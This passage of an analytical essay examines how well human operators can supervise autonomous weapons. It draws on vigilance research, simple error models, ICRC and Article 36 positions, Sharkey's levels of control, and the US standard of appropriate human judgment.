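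A better machine usually reduces wrongful attacks even if the supervisor pays less attention. With one error per thousand attacks, halving *d* raises the number that get through from 0.52 to 0.76, which is still far below 5.2. But a small improvement in the machine can increase wrongful attacks. In the last row, the machine makes 10 percent fewer errors, but the supervisor pays a little less attention and slightly more wrongful attacks get through.

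In the starting case, the supervised battery makes 5.2 wrongful attacks per thousand. An unsupervised battery with an error rate below 0.52 percent would make fewer. This comparison illustrates Davidovic's objection, although a supervisor who stopped even a few of the second battery's errors would reduce wrongful attacks further.

A visual search experiment gives a rough idea of how much *d* might fall. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of trials did. At those rates, *d* would fall from 0.93 to 0.70. With *t* at 0.8 and 1,000 attacks, the number of remaining wrongful attacks would still drop from 128 to 4.4, because errors would be 50 times rarer. A decline in detection of that size would not cancel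 large improvements in the machine.

More use of the weapon could increase the number of errors that get through. If an armed force responds to a tenfold drop in the error rate by making ten times as many attacks, the battery again makes 10 errors. With *d* at 0.3, 7.6 of them get through, compared with 5.2 originally.

### The cost of stopping correct attacks

So far, a supervisor who stops every launch does best under the formula. That supervisor would let no wrongful attack through but would leave the airfield undefended. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models people checking automated work, holds the false-alarm rate constant because a checker could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything.

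Suppose the supervisor in the starting case also stops 5 percent of the 990 correct attacks. That is about 50 needless vetoes to prevent 4.8 wrongful attacks, or roughly ten needless vetoes for each wrongful attack prevented. The veto is worth having only if a wrongful attack is more than ten times as bad as a drone that gets through. If errors fall to one in a thousand and *d* falls to 0.3, while the supervisor still stops 5 percent of correct attacks, the ratio rises to over 200 to one.

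A sensible supervisor would respond to rarer errors by demanding more evidence before stopping a launch. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which applies signal detection theory to autonomous weapons, calculates the best threshold from the probability of a signal and the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes. For a veto, the rule is to stop the attack when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right, where

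β = [(1 − *e*) / *e*] × (cost of a needless veto / cost of a wrongful attack)

Suppose a wrongful attack is 50 times as bad as a needless veto, and the supervisor's sensitivity *d′* stays at 2.7, as in the earlier example of an alert operator. If one attack in a hundred is an error, β is about 2, and the best policy stops 86 percent of errors and 5 percent of correct attacks. If one in a thousand is an error, β is about 20, and the best policy stops only 60 percent of errors and 0.7 percent of correct attacks.

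This supervisor never gets tired or bored, but still catches a smaller share of errors when they are rare. Some of the failure described in premise 3 may therefore be good judgment about when to interfere. Training that makes operators more suspicious would raise *d* but also produce more needless vetoes. A display that makes helicopters easier to tell from drones could improve both.

### Correlated errors, responsibility and dignity

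The formula treats all errors as equally easy to notice, but whatever misleads the software may also mislead the operator, as when the Patriot crews relied on wrong signals from their own radar systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a human checker's independence from a machine "erodes with exposure" because people adopt the machine's assumptions.

Suppose half of the battery's 10 errors are obvious and half are hard to see, and the supervisor has a 90 percent chance of noticing each obvious error and a 30 percent chance of noticing each hard one. The average is 60 percent, so with *t* at 0.8, 5.2 wrongful attacks again remain. If engineers then eliminate the obvious errors, they halve the machine's errors, but wrongful attacks fall only to 3.8, because the supervisor, though just as alert as before, now detects errors at a rate of 30 percent. The supervisor will do better than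 this if machines mostly make mistakes that people easily notice, as in Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples.

Errors can also come in clusters. One software fault might cause all 10 wrongful launches in a single hour. A supervisor who recognises the first error and switches the battery off prevents the other nine, while one who trusts the software may let all 10 through. The average error rate can be the same as when errors are spread over a year, but the worst day is much more harmful.

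The formula also has no term for responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, everyone involved may have a defence. The commander could argue that the error was unforeseeable, and the programmers that they could not test for every battlefield, so a court might find that nobody had the necessary intent or knowledge. Reducing wrongful attacks from 5.2 to 0.76 would not settle who is responsible for those that remain. Wood replies that people who understand a weapon's limits and choose to use it remain responsible for the result. A supervisor who had almost no chance of intervening is hard to blame, even if they were officially on duty.

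Objections based on dignity do not depend on how many errors a weapon makes. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than humans do. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise hold that machines should not make decisions about human life. Davidovic, by contrast, sees no significant moral difference between choosing one human target and defining a group of targets from equally good information. The dignity objection has little force against a battery that shoots down unmanned drones, but evidence about vigilance cannot answer it when the weapon hunts soldiers.

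## How the ICRC uses human-factors evidence

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, warned in 2019 that people often supervise autonomous systems badly. In 2021 it asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, but it does not base the bans on that warning, and it still wants human supervisors for the weapons it would allow.

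### What a supervisor needs

In June 2018 the ICRC invited experts in robotics and artificial intelligence to Geneva to discuss what civilian machines, such as autopilots and industrial robots, could teach armed forces about human control. It published its conclusions in August 2019 and also gave the UN expert group a summary as a working paper. In both, the ICRC said that on-the-loop supervision requires the operator to have situation awareness, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as physical controls or a permanent link to a distant weapon.

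Even so, the ICRC warns that on-the-loop control is "not a panacea" because of automation bias, poor situation awareness and the moral buffer, in which operators shift moral responsibility to the machine because they see it as a legitimate authority. The ICRC takes the idea of the moral buffer from Cummings, who later led the experiment with four drones. An operator with automation bias believes the battery's label that the helicopter is hostile, while an operator behind a moral buffer may doubt the label but let the countdown run anyway because the decision seems to be the battery's. Researchers who only count changed answers in their experiments cannot distinguish between these two operators.

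The ICRC lists poor situation awareness among the problems that arise even when supervision meets the three conditions, which is a little odd because poor situation awareness means that supervision has failed one of them. The ICRC probably means that designers can provide the right information but cannot ensure that the operator has absorbed it by the time it is needed.

Supervisors also need to know roughly what the machine will do next, or they cannot judge when to step in. This is easier in a predictable environment, and the ICRC notes that most existing autonomous weapons do specific tasks in tightly constrained environments.

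The vigilance decrement does not appear in the working paper or in the 2019 report's chapter on human control. The nearest passage lists limited attention span, stress and fatigue among the general weaknesses of human control, but the ICRC does not return to them when it explains why on-the-loop supervision fails. It does suggest designing weapons so that they always give an alert, and enough time to respond, before they attack, which might help a bored operator. But the battery would give the same alert before 300 correct launches as before the wrong one, so the operator could not tell from the alert that a launch was a mistake.

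The ICRC concludes that keeping people in direct control of selecting and attacking targets is most effective. For weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, it calls supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate them "absolute minimum requirements".

### Three kinds of control

The ICRC came closer to the research on vigilance in a joint project with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) calls people bad supervisors by default because human attention is "neither constant nor consistent". It quotes the commander in charge of the US Patriot batteries in 2003, who asked how to establish vigilance in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is one officer's description of the problem Mackworth studied, not a measurement of it. The report also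 stresses that its views are not the official views of the ICRC.

The ICRC describes three main risks of supervision. It uses "over-trust" to cover both automation bias and complacency. Under-trust leads operators to override a machine that is right, and the ICRC's example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Out-of-the-loop problems occur when an operator who has not been following events cannot catch up fast enough in an emergency.

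The Patriot accidents show how hard it is to match a failure to just one of these labels. The ICRC's 2019 report cites a study of the Patriot when describing air-defence systems that shot down aircraft before an operator could deactivate them, which suggests a lack of time. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the two friendly-fire incidents of 2003 to out-of-the-loop problems, while Army investigators found a culture of unquestioning trust. All three factors may have contributed.

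One response is to add people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Murphy and Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Under the formula, a single drone with one payload would need three people, and four such drones would need nine. In the MIT experiment, one person supervised four vehicles. Following the formula would give up much of the personnel savings that make autonomous weapons attractive to armed forces.

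Boulanin and colleagues conclude that in most situations a supervisor cannot be the only safeguard. They recommend combining three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, where and how long it operates, and the effects it can have. They also include fail-safe mechanisms. The battery's crew might limit it to small, low-flying objects and switch it on for only ten minutes.
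- Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon. The crew might close the airspace and warn approaching aircraft by radio.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. For the battery, this is the operator at the screen.

Closing the airspace protects the helicopter even if the operator is asleep, provided its pilot knows about the closure. Environmental controls can fail too. Armies fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but this did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

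Boulanin and colleagues also think that the people who use the weapon must still be able to make judgements about the specific attack, whatever engineers and planners have done earlier. They do not think that careful design can replace this control.

### Why the ICRC wants two bans

The ICRC (2021) asked for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If users cannot anticipate what will trigger a weapon, they cannot direct it at military targets or limit the harm it does. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate in this way. The ICRC worries most about machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, because users may not be able to explain why the software selected a target and the software may keep changing during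 use.

The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its ethical argument is that such weapons reduce a human life to sensor data and remove the possibility that someone will choose to hold fire even though the law would permit an attack. Its legal argument is that soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack, and their status can change within seconds. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a soldier who is laying down a weapon to surrender and another who is about to shoulder one and fire. The two movements could look alike to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

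None of these arguments depends on operators being tired, bored or too trusting. An unpredictable weapon would still be unpredictable under a tireless supervisor, who would struggle to judge when to intervene.

The ban on targeting people depends more on the evidence about supervision. A tireless supervisor with enough time could spare a surrendering soldier and restore some of the restraint that the ICRC fears losing. Boulanin and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons remove the user's discretion not to shoot, except under this kind of supervision, but they leave open whether a veto is enough human involvement in a decision to use force. Defenders of autonomous anti-personnel weapons might therefore promise to supervise them. Evidence that supervisors are unreliable makes that promise less credible and so indirectly supports the ban, but the ICRC does not use the evidence this way.

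### Where supervision stands among the limits

The ICRC does not want to prohibit every autonomous weapon. In an advocacy paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) describes its aim as "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones. Its 2021 position lists four kinds of limit for the rest:

1. limits on targets, for example to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, warships and military radars
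2. limits on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates
3. limits on the situation, for example to places without civilians
4. requirements for effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation

The ICRC lists supervision last among its limits on autonomous weapons, though it does not present the list as a ranking. The other limits are partly there to make supervision workable. When a weapon operates briefly in a small area, its supervisor has less to follow and circumstances have less time to change.

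In 2021 the ICRC also predicted that supervision would get worse, because greater speed, greater scale and more reliance on AI would leave operators less able to make sense of information, deliberate and act in time. This prediction has little connection to Mackworth's clock experiments, because the ICRC's operators would have too much to deal with, while Mackworth's observers had almost nothing to do. In the formula for wrongful attacks, speed mainly lowers *t*, the chance of acting in time, while the vigilance decrement lowers *d*, the chance of noticing the error.

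### The position papers of 2025 and 2026

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC places the main legal judgement before activation. It regards each strike as part of an attack that begins when a person switches the weapon on. Commanders must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make while active, anywhere in its area, would be lawful. Before switching on the battery, its crew would have to ask whether a medical helicopter might cross the area. The operator's veto is an addition to that assessment, not a substitute for it.

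Supervision still has a legal purpose. Attackers who learn that they are about to hit something other than a military target must call off the attack if they feasibly can, and a supervisor who can deactivate the weapon makes this possible. In a revised version of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, dated December 2025 and posted in March 2026, the ICRC argues that using a weapon too fast for anyone to intervene does not excuse a failure to take precautions. If the attacker could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets a person intervene and so reduces harm to civilians, the law may require that weapon instead.

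The ICRC's argument is nearly the reverse of Singapore's, which is that air defence is too fast for human intervention, so the rules should not require it. But they disagree less than it seems, because the ICRC's rule would allow a fast weapon when no slower one is feasible, as may be the case against an incoming missile. A slower weapon is probably feasible against a radar that has stood on the same hill for a month.

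The ICRC also qualifies its demand for supervision. It says states should ensure "to the maximum extent feasible" that a user can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

By August 2026 the UN expert group's draft report included a requirement for human judgement and control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep that requirement and its practical detail. It also proposes adding a ban on weapons that target people and a restriction to military objectives by nature, which earlier drafts had included. To explain the restriction, the ICRC describes a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A supervisor would have to notice the change in time to protect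 the passengers, whereas a rule against targeting buses would protect them even if nobody noticed.

On 18 November 2026, the ICRC warned states in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Treaty talks in Geneva ended days later without a commitment to binding rules. On 24 November, ICRC president Spoljaric raised the same theme at the UN Security Council (*ICRC president*, 2026).

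As the ICRC moved from technical advice to legal proposals, it left out most of the psychology. The table compares how four of its main publications discuss supervision. "In part" marks a publication that describes something close to the problem without naming it.

| Failure | ICRC, 2019 | Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | ICRC, 2021 | ICRC, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Yes | Yes | No | No |
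| Poor situation awareness | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
| Moral buffer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Distrust of a correct machine | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lack of time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vigilance decrement | No | In part | No | No |

Lack of time is the only failure that all four discuss explicitly. It is also the easiest to write into law, because a lawyer can ask whether a weapon gives its operator ten seconds or none but can't determine the operator's attention from a specification.

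### Whether the ICRC can distrust supervision and still require it

The ICRC accepts premise 3 of the argument for a ban, that supervisors often fail. It avoids the conclusion by rejecting premise 2, that real-time supervision is the only means of preventing wrongful attacks. It can therefore consistently require supervision alongside other safeguards, even though supervision is a weak one.

Some invented figures for the battery show why. Suppose it makes 10 errors in 1,000 attacks and an inattentive supervisor stops 24 percent of them (*d* = 0.3, *t* = 0.8), leaving 7.6 wrongful attacks. If strict limits on area and duration reduce the errors to 2, then 2 wrongful attacks remain without the supervisor and about 1.5 with the supervisor.

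The supervisor helps only if the other limits stay in place. If the commander feels reassured by having someone at the screen and runs the battery closer to a flight path, errors might rise from 2 to 3. About 2.3 wrongful attacks would then remain, more than the 2 under strict limits with no supervisor. At this level of attentiveness, the supervisor's benefit disappears if errors rise by about a third. The ICRC's proposal offers some protection against this because it would make the other limits legally binding too.

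The ICRC's demand that supervision be "effective" is harder to defend because it does not specify how many errors a supervisor has to catch. On a lenient reading, a trained person with a screen, a working link and a few seconds would be enough, and the rule would permit much of what the ICRC warned about in 2019. On a strict reading, the supervisor would have to stop nearly every wrongful attack. Few crews might manage that, and the rule could become what Wood calls a ban in disguise. The three conditions from 2019 resolve only part of this problem. An inspector can time the countdown and test the link, but situation awareness is harder to verify because it varies during a shift.

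The ICRC's position has also softened. In 2019 it treated supervision as an absolute minimum, but its revised position paper asks for supervision as far as feasible, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback. This avoids requiring supervision that would be impossible for a weapon that has to stop a missile within seconds. But the fallback only limits how long a weapon can attack, while a supervisor can also stop a mistaken attack while the weapon is active. A Harpy that disables itself after an hour cannot attack a radar that the enemy moves next to a school in the third hour. However, if an air-defence battery mistakes a helicopter for a threat during a raid, it will already have fired by the time it switches itself off.

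## Meaningful human control in Article 36 and the scholarly literature

The ICRC asks for effective supervision without saying how effective it has to be. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, faced the same problem with the word "control" in 2013 and proposed the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which spread quickly through the UN talks. Scholars have since given the phrase several meanings, some of which require an attentive person at the screen and some of which would allow no one to be watching it.

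### The person who presses the button

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, it would be only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, and this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

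The two statements fit together only if setting up the mission counts as controlling the attack. Article 36 thought it should not count, since a person always sets some parameters, even for the most autonomous weapon anyone envisages. It asked for three things in each attack:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects and the reason why the system suggested a particular object.
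- **Action.** A person does something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum for diplomats from November 2013, Article 36 explained what it wanted "meaningful" to exclude. Having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee meaningful control if, for example, that person presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. Article 36 (2015) repeated the point in a briefing on British policy. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) makes the related argument that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in or on the loop.

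The person with the button may be wide awake but lacks information, so the example has little to do with Mackworth's tired observers.

The memorandum also treats limits on area and time as a form of control. It describes artillery shells that search the ground below them for the heat of a vehicle engine and strike the first match. The commander chooses the area but not the vehicle. If the area is small and the search short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there. Otherwise the shell may hit a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Nobody supervises such a shell in flight, so Article 36's concept included a form of control without a supervisor from its first year.

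### Four elements of control

By 2016 the organisation had a fuller account. Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not supply that control. "Meaningful" marks a threshold somewhere above the button-presser, which states would have to negotiate. Article 36 proposed four elements for them to discuss:

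1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
3. A person judges and acts in good time, and timely intervention remains possible.
4. Someone is accountable, including those who build the weapon and supply the information.

None of the elements comes with a minimum. Article 36 says openly that they do not settle how much control is enough.

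Article 36 is more definite about what people must control. International humanitarian law requires commanders to make certain judgements about each attack, and Article 36 infers that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. But one attack can include several strikes on several objects, and the law does not specify how far apart they may be. A government could treat a week of strikes across a province as a single attack and have a commander approve it once. Article 36 wants a rule on human control partly to prevent this.

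The qualification "over individual attacks" soon began to disappear. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in 2014 that without it people could take "meaningful human control" to mean control over weapons, over their critical functions or over attacks. Human Rights Watch (2016), for example, defined it as control over the selection and engagement of targets. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* states in its abstract that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

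Many of the elements of meaningful human control nevertheless appear in the UN expert group's draft. Human Rights Watch lists limits on the weapon's operation, a responsible chain of command, and assurances that only a human can change the weapon's mission parameters.

### How much psychology Article 36 used

Article 36 relied very little on human-factors research. *Killer Robots* draws on parliamentary answers and defence doctrine. In 2016, Article 36's central argument was a legal one, that the rules of war address human beings and so human beings must apply them, however capable machines become. Experiments on operators could neither establish nor refute that argument.

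Roff and Moyes (2016) mention operator psychology only in passing in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They want designers to give operators enough feedback for situation awareness and to build for the practical user rather than "an ideal user in a lab". They add that over-confidence in a system can produce bias, but they cite no experiments. They also allow "another system, process, or human" to make the timely intervention, which some technologies might require within picoseconds. An automatic cut-off could therefore do the job that most people imagine a human supervisor doing.

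Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turns the elements of meaningful human control into questions for states' reviews of new weapons. On intervention, it says reviewers should ask how long the weapon operates, whether it reports enough for a commander to judge if it should continue, and whether the commander can switch it off. It does not require them to ask whether anyone will still be reading those reports after several hours.

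Automation bias received more attention later. The UN draft had discussed it alongside harmful bias in software, such as bias against particular groups of people. Article 36's comments, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), call automation bias "a completely different issue" that threatens to make human decisions nominal. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026), Guyot and Moyes go further and want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until rules are in place. They say the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation". Like the ICRC's prediction about faster weapons, this worry concerns people who have too much to do rather than too little.

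### Sharkey on fast and slow reasoning

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts, starts from psychology instead. His chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016) classifies weapons by the kind of control people have over them. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) is a short version for diplomats.

It rests on a distinction that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Automatic reasoning is quick and handles routine or practised activities, such as cycling or tennis. Deliberative reasoning is slow and handles problems such as a diplomatic decision. The automatic answer comes first. People can override it, but this takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily interferes. Sharkey names four properties of automatic reasoning that make it dangerous for judging targets:

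- **It suppresses doubt.** If something looks like a legitimate target, the observer feels certain that it is one.
- **It invents causes and intentions.** An observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and concludes that they are loading rifles.
- **It believes and confirms.** People accept the computer's suggestion, which is automation bias, and then favour evidence that agrees with it.
- **It ignores missing evidence.** A man firing a rifle seems hostile to anyone who has not looked round and seen the wolf that is after his goats.

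All four could affect the battery operator within seconds. The screen labels the helicopter "hostile", and its descent towards the airfield looks like an attack run. An operator relying on automatic reasoning does not ask whether a medical flight is due.

Sharkey then ranks five levels of control. The third column of the table adds what happens at each level if the person does nothing.

| Level | Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
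|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | No attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Attack | Unacceptable |
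| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Attack | Unacceptable |

Level 4, the on-the-loop arrangement, ranks above only weapons with no human involvement. One reason for the low ranking is that overruling the machine takes deliberation, because the operator has to search for other explanations and missing facts, and the time allowed may be long enough only for an automatic reaction. The other reason is that the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects, which Sharkey argues undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. Attackers must by law treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt, but at level 4 the attack goes ahead even if the operator is still in doubt when time runs out. At level 3, an operator in doubt could withhold approval.

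A longer countdown would weaken the objection about time but not the one about the default, so Sharkey's case against the veto does not rest on psychology alone.

The evidence is weaker than the firm verdicts suggest. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of the Tomahawk experiment, in which students made more mistakes when the computer's first choice was wrong. But the students chose from a ranked list of three missiles, which resembles level 2, and someone else had already picked the target. Sharkey warns that ranked lists invite automation bias at level 2, and the experiment supports that warning better than it supports a ban on level 3. Sharkey also blames the Patriot shootdowns on the need to veto quickly, but that is only one of several explanations.

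Automatic reasoning can also be skilled, as Sharkey's own example of tennis shows. With enough practice, an operator might recognise a helicopter's track as quickly as a player reads a serve. That would help with errors that crews have rehearsed, but not with unexpected ones. Cummings agrees in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that time pressure biases people's targeting decisions, but suggests that autonomous weapons could help.

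Sharkey ends with five conditions for meaningful control. A commander or operator needs:

1. full awareness of the target area when starting the attack
2. the ability to perceive and react to changes since the planning
3. active mental participation in the attack
4. enough time to deliberate
5. a means of stopping the attack quickly

Neither boredom nor the vigilance decrement appears in the guidelines, although a bored operator would plainly fail the third condition.

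### Three jobs for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, grant that the vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped governments with different views to discuss it. They give the term content by identifying three roles for the human: a fail-safe who catches the machine's malfunctions, a person whom a court can hold responsible, and a moral agent who makes the decisions about life, injury and property.

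Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules rather than a single rule for all weapons, because weapons differ in how far they endanger these roles. The "if" part describes the weapon's purpose and targets, where it operates, and how it processes information and moves. The "then" part assigns one of Sharkey's levels. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree on any exception.

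They suggest some exceptions. Level 3 may be enough if commanders chose the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It is also the minimum for a weapon that attacks people in a place without civilians, such as the South Korean border sentry SGR-A1, because someone has to notice if a soldier surrenders. Level 4 may be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and shells. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making count in favour of levels 1 and 2. The airfield battery would probably qualify for level 4, but the Harpy would not.

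Amoroso and Tamburrini thus accept for some weapons an arrangement that Sharkey rejects for all of them. They also describe it without the time limit. Sharkey's level 4 gives the human "restricted time to veto", while in their version the human "retains the power to override" the software. An operator with four seconds to act has that power only formally.

Their "if" conditions do not include the length of the countdown or the shift. They deal with the quality of supervision separately, through training against automation bias, displays that people can interpret, and software that explains its choice of target. In 2019 they conceded that explanations from machine-learning systems were still hard to obtain. These measures help an operator who is watching the screen but do not prevent lapses in attention.

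### Reasons, responsibility and the wider organisation

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt their definition of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. The adapted definition does not refer to a supervisor's veto.

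Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. One can test this by changing the facts, for example by asking whether the battery would hold its fire if the approaching object carried patients instead of explosives. The system includes the crew and their procedures as well as the software.

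The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. This person could be the operator, an engineer or the commander. A battery might therefore be under meaningful human control without a supervisor, and having a supervisor might not be enough.

The account explains better than a loop diagram why a person with a button may control nothing, but it is much harder to apply. No system responds to every relevant fact, and a weapons inspector cannot determine from the two conditions whether a battery that misclassifies one helicopter in a thousand tracks human reasons well enough.

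Jan Maarten Schraagen, a human-factors researcher, looks at the organisation around the weapon. His *Bounded Autonomy* compares autonomy with human rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon called "bounded" because people decide with limited knowledge and computing power. Machine autonomy is bounded too. The Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns that defend ships search for threats within limits of speed and angle set by their operators, and a person has to switch them on. In Schraagen's view, these bounds make meaningful human control possible.

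Schraagen also criticises reducing a complicated activity to one person's task. Engineers who treat driving as seeing objects and reacting to them overlook how drivers read other people's intentions. A driver who sees a cyclist approach fast and avoid eye contact may wait, despite having the right of way. Military targeting is also a collective activity, and hundreds of people may work for months before an attack. This is a problem for much of the vigilance debate, which starts with a lone operator at a screen. If a helicopter is in danger, whoever set the speed limits or failed to pass on the flight plan may have made the mistake.

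The wider view of human control can make it harder to determine who is responsible, because many people are involved. Setting bounds on a weapon does not remove the need to catch errors, either. Schraagen acknowledges that the guns on ships will also destroy friendly targets that match their criteria.

### Four seconds or four minutes

Two hypothetical missile batteries run the same software, and each has just marked a medical helicopter as hostile. A fresh and alert operator at the first has four seconds to veto the launch, while an operator three hours into a dull shift at the second has four minutes. Neither crew can abort a missile in flight.

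In the earlier time budget, a veto took 18 seconds. Even at twice that speed, the alert operator needs nine seconds and fails. The bored operator succeeds if they look at the screen within the first 222 seconds and recognise the helicopter. If they glanced at the screen at random times, averaging about 42 glances an hour like the distracted runner-up in the MIT drone experiment, they would have a 92 percent chance of looking in time.

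A glance may not be enough to recognise the helicopter. Suppose a bored operator who looks in time recognises it in only one case in three. That operator still stops about 31 percent of such errors. An alert operator who notices 90 percent of the errors but acts in time on only 5 percent of those stops 4.5 percent, and would have to act in time on about a third of them to match the bored operator. These figures are partly invented, and a bored operator who falls asleep for half an hour stops no errors during that time. But they show that even an attentive operator stops few errors without enough time to act.

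Taking more time also has a military disadvantage. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 12 kilometres in four minutes, so the second battery has to identify it at least that far away.

Sharkey would reject both arrangements, because the alert operator has no time to deliberate and the bored one is not taking an active part. The theory of automatic reasoning explains only the first failure, since someone looking at a phone has not reasoned badly about the helicopter. Evidence about vigilance therefore supports Sharkey's verdict on level 4 but adds a cause of failure that the guidelines leave out. It also raises a problem even at level 1, where Sharkey wants a person to react to changes after the planning, because with a missile that flies for an hour that person has to keep watch.

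The damage to Amoroso and Tamburrini's account is more serious, because it affects their exception for defensive weapons. At both batteries someone "retains the power to override", yet neither operator is a dependable fail-safe. The two cases differ on responsibility. Nobody could fairly blame the operator who had four seconds to do something that takes nine. The bored operator had enough time to override, although the officers who scheduled the shift would share the blame if they knew what long watches do to people. Moral agency is missing in both cases, because no human decided that the helicopter's crew should die. Amoroso and Tamburrini could repair the exception by adding a minimum countdown and a maximum watch length to their "if" conditions. Their default of levels 1 and 2 is largely unaffected, since nothing is launched if the person who has to choose the target is inattentive.

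How Article 36 should judge the two batteries depends on what counts as an attack. If switching on the battery for ten minutes over a small area is one attack, the commander's informed decision may supply most of the control, and the operator's alertness matters less. If every launch is a separate attack, somebody has to judge each one, and the evidence about vigilance becomes a serious problem. The 2017 review questions would also tend to put weight on the wrong feature of the second battery. Because it reports to its operator and gives ample time to switch it off, it could meet the test for intervention even while nobody was watching.

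For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, control depends less on the four seconds or the boredom than on whether the whole arrangement responds to the fact that the object is a medical helicopter, and whether someone understood the arrangement's weaknesses and accepted responsibility. That person's understanding has to include the research on vigilance. A commander who counts on a tired operator to catch errors does not know what the system can do, and so may fail the tracing condition, while one who knows the operator's limits and closes the airspace may meet it even if the operator sleeps.

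Schraagen's account depends just as little on the operator's alertness. If the crew had set the minimum target speed above that of a helicopter, neither battery would have fired. Such a setting is close to Wood's proposal to control weapons by limiting what they can attack. But drones can fly as slowly as helicopters, so a minimum speed that spares every helicopter would also let those drones through.

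## The US standard of appropriate human judgment

The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) explains that the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not receive, let alone unguided ones. Horowitz ran the aircraft-identification experiments with Kahn and worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2023. The directive's standard is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment hours before a weapon fires.

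Evidence about inattentive supervisors therefore has little bearing on much of the policy. The main exception is a group of defensive weapons that the directive exempts from its toughest review if an operator can stop them, because the policy then relies on that operator to monitor the weapon.

### What the directive requires

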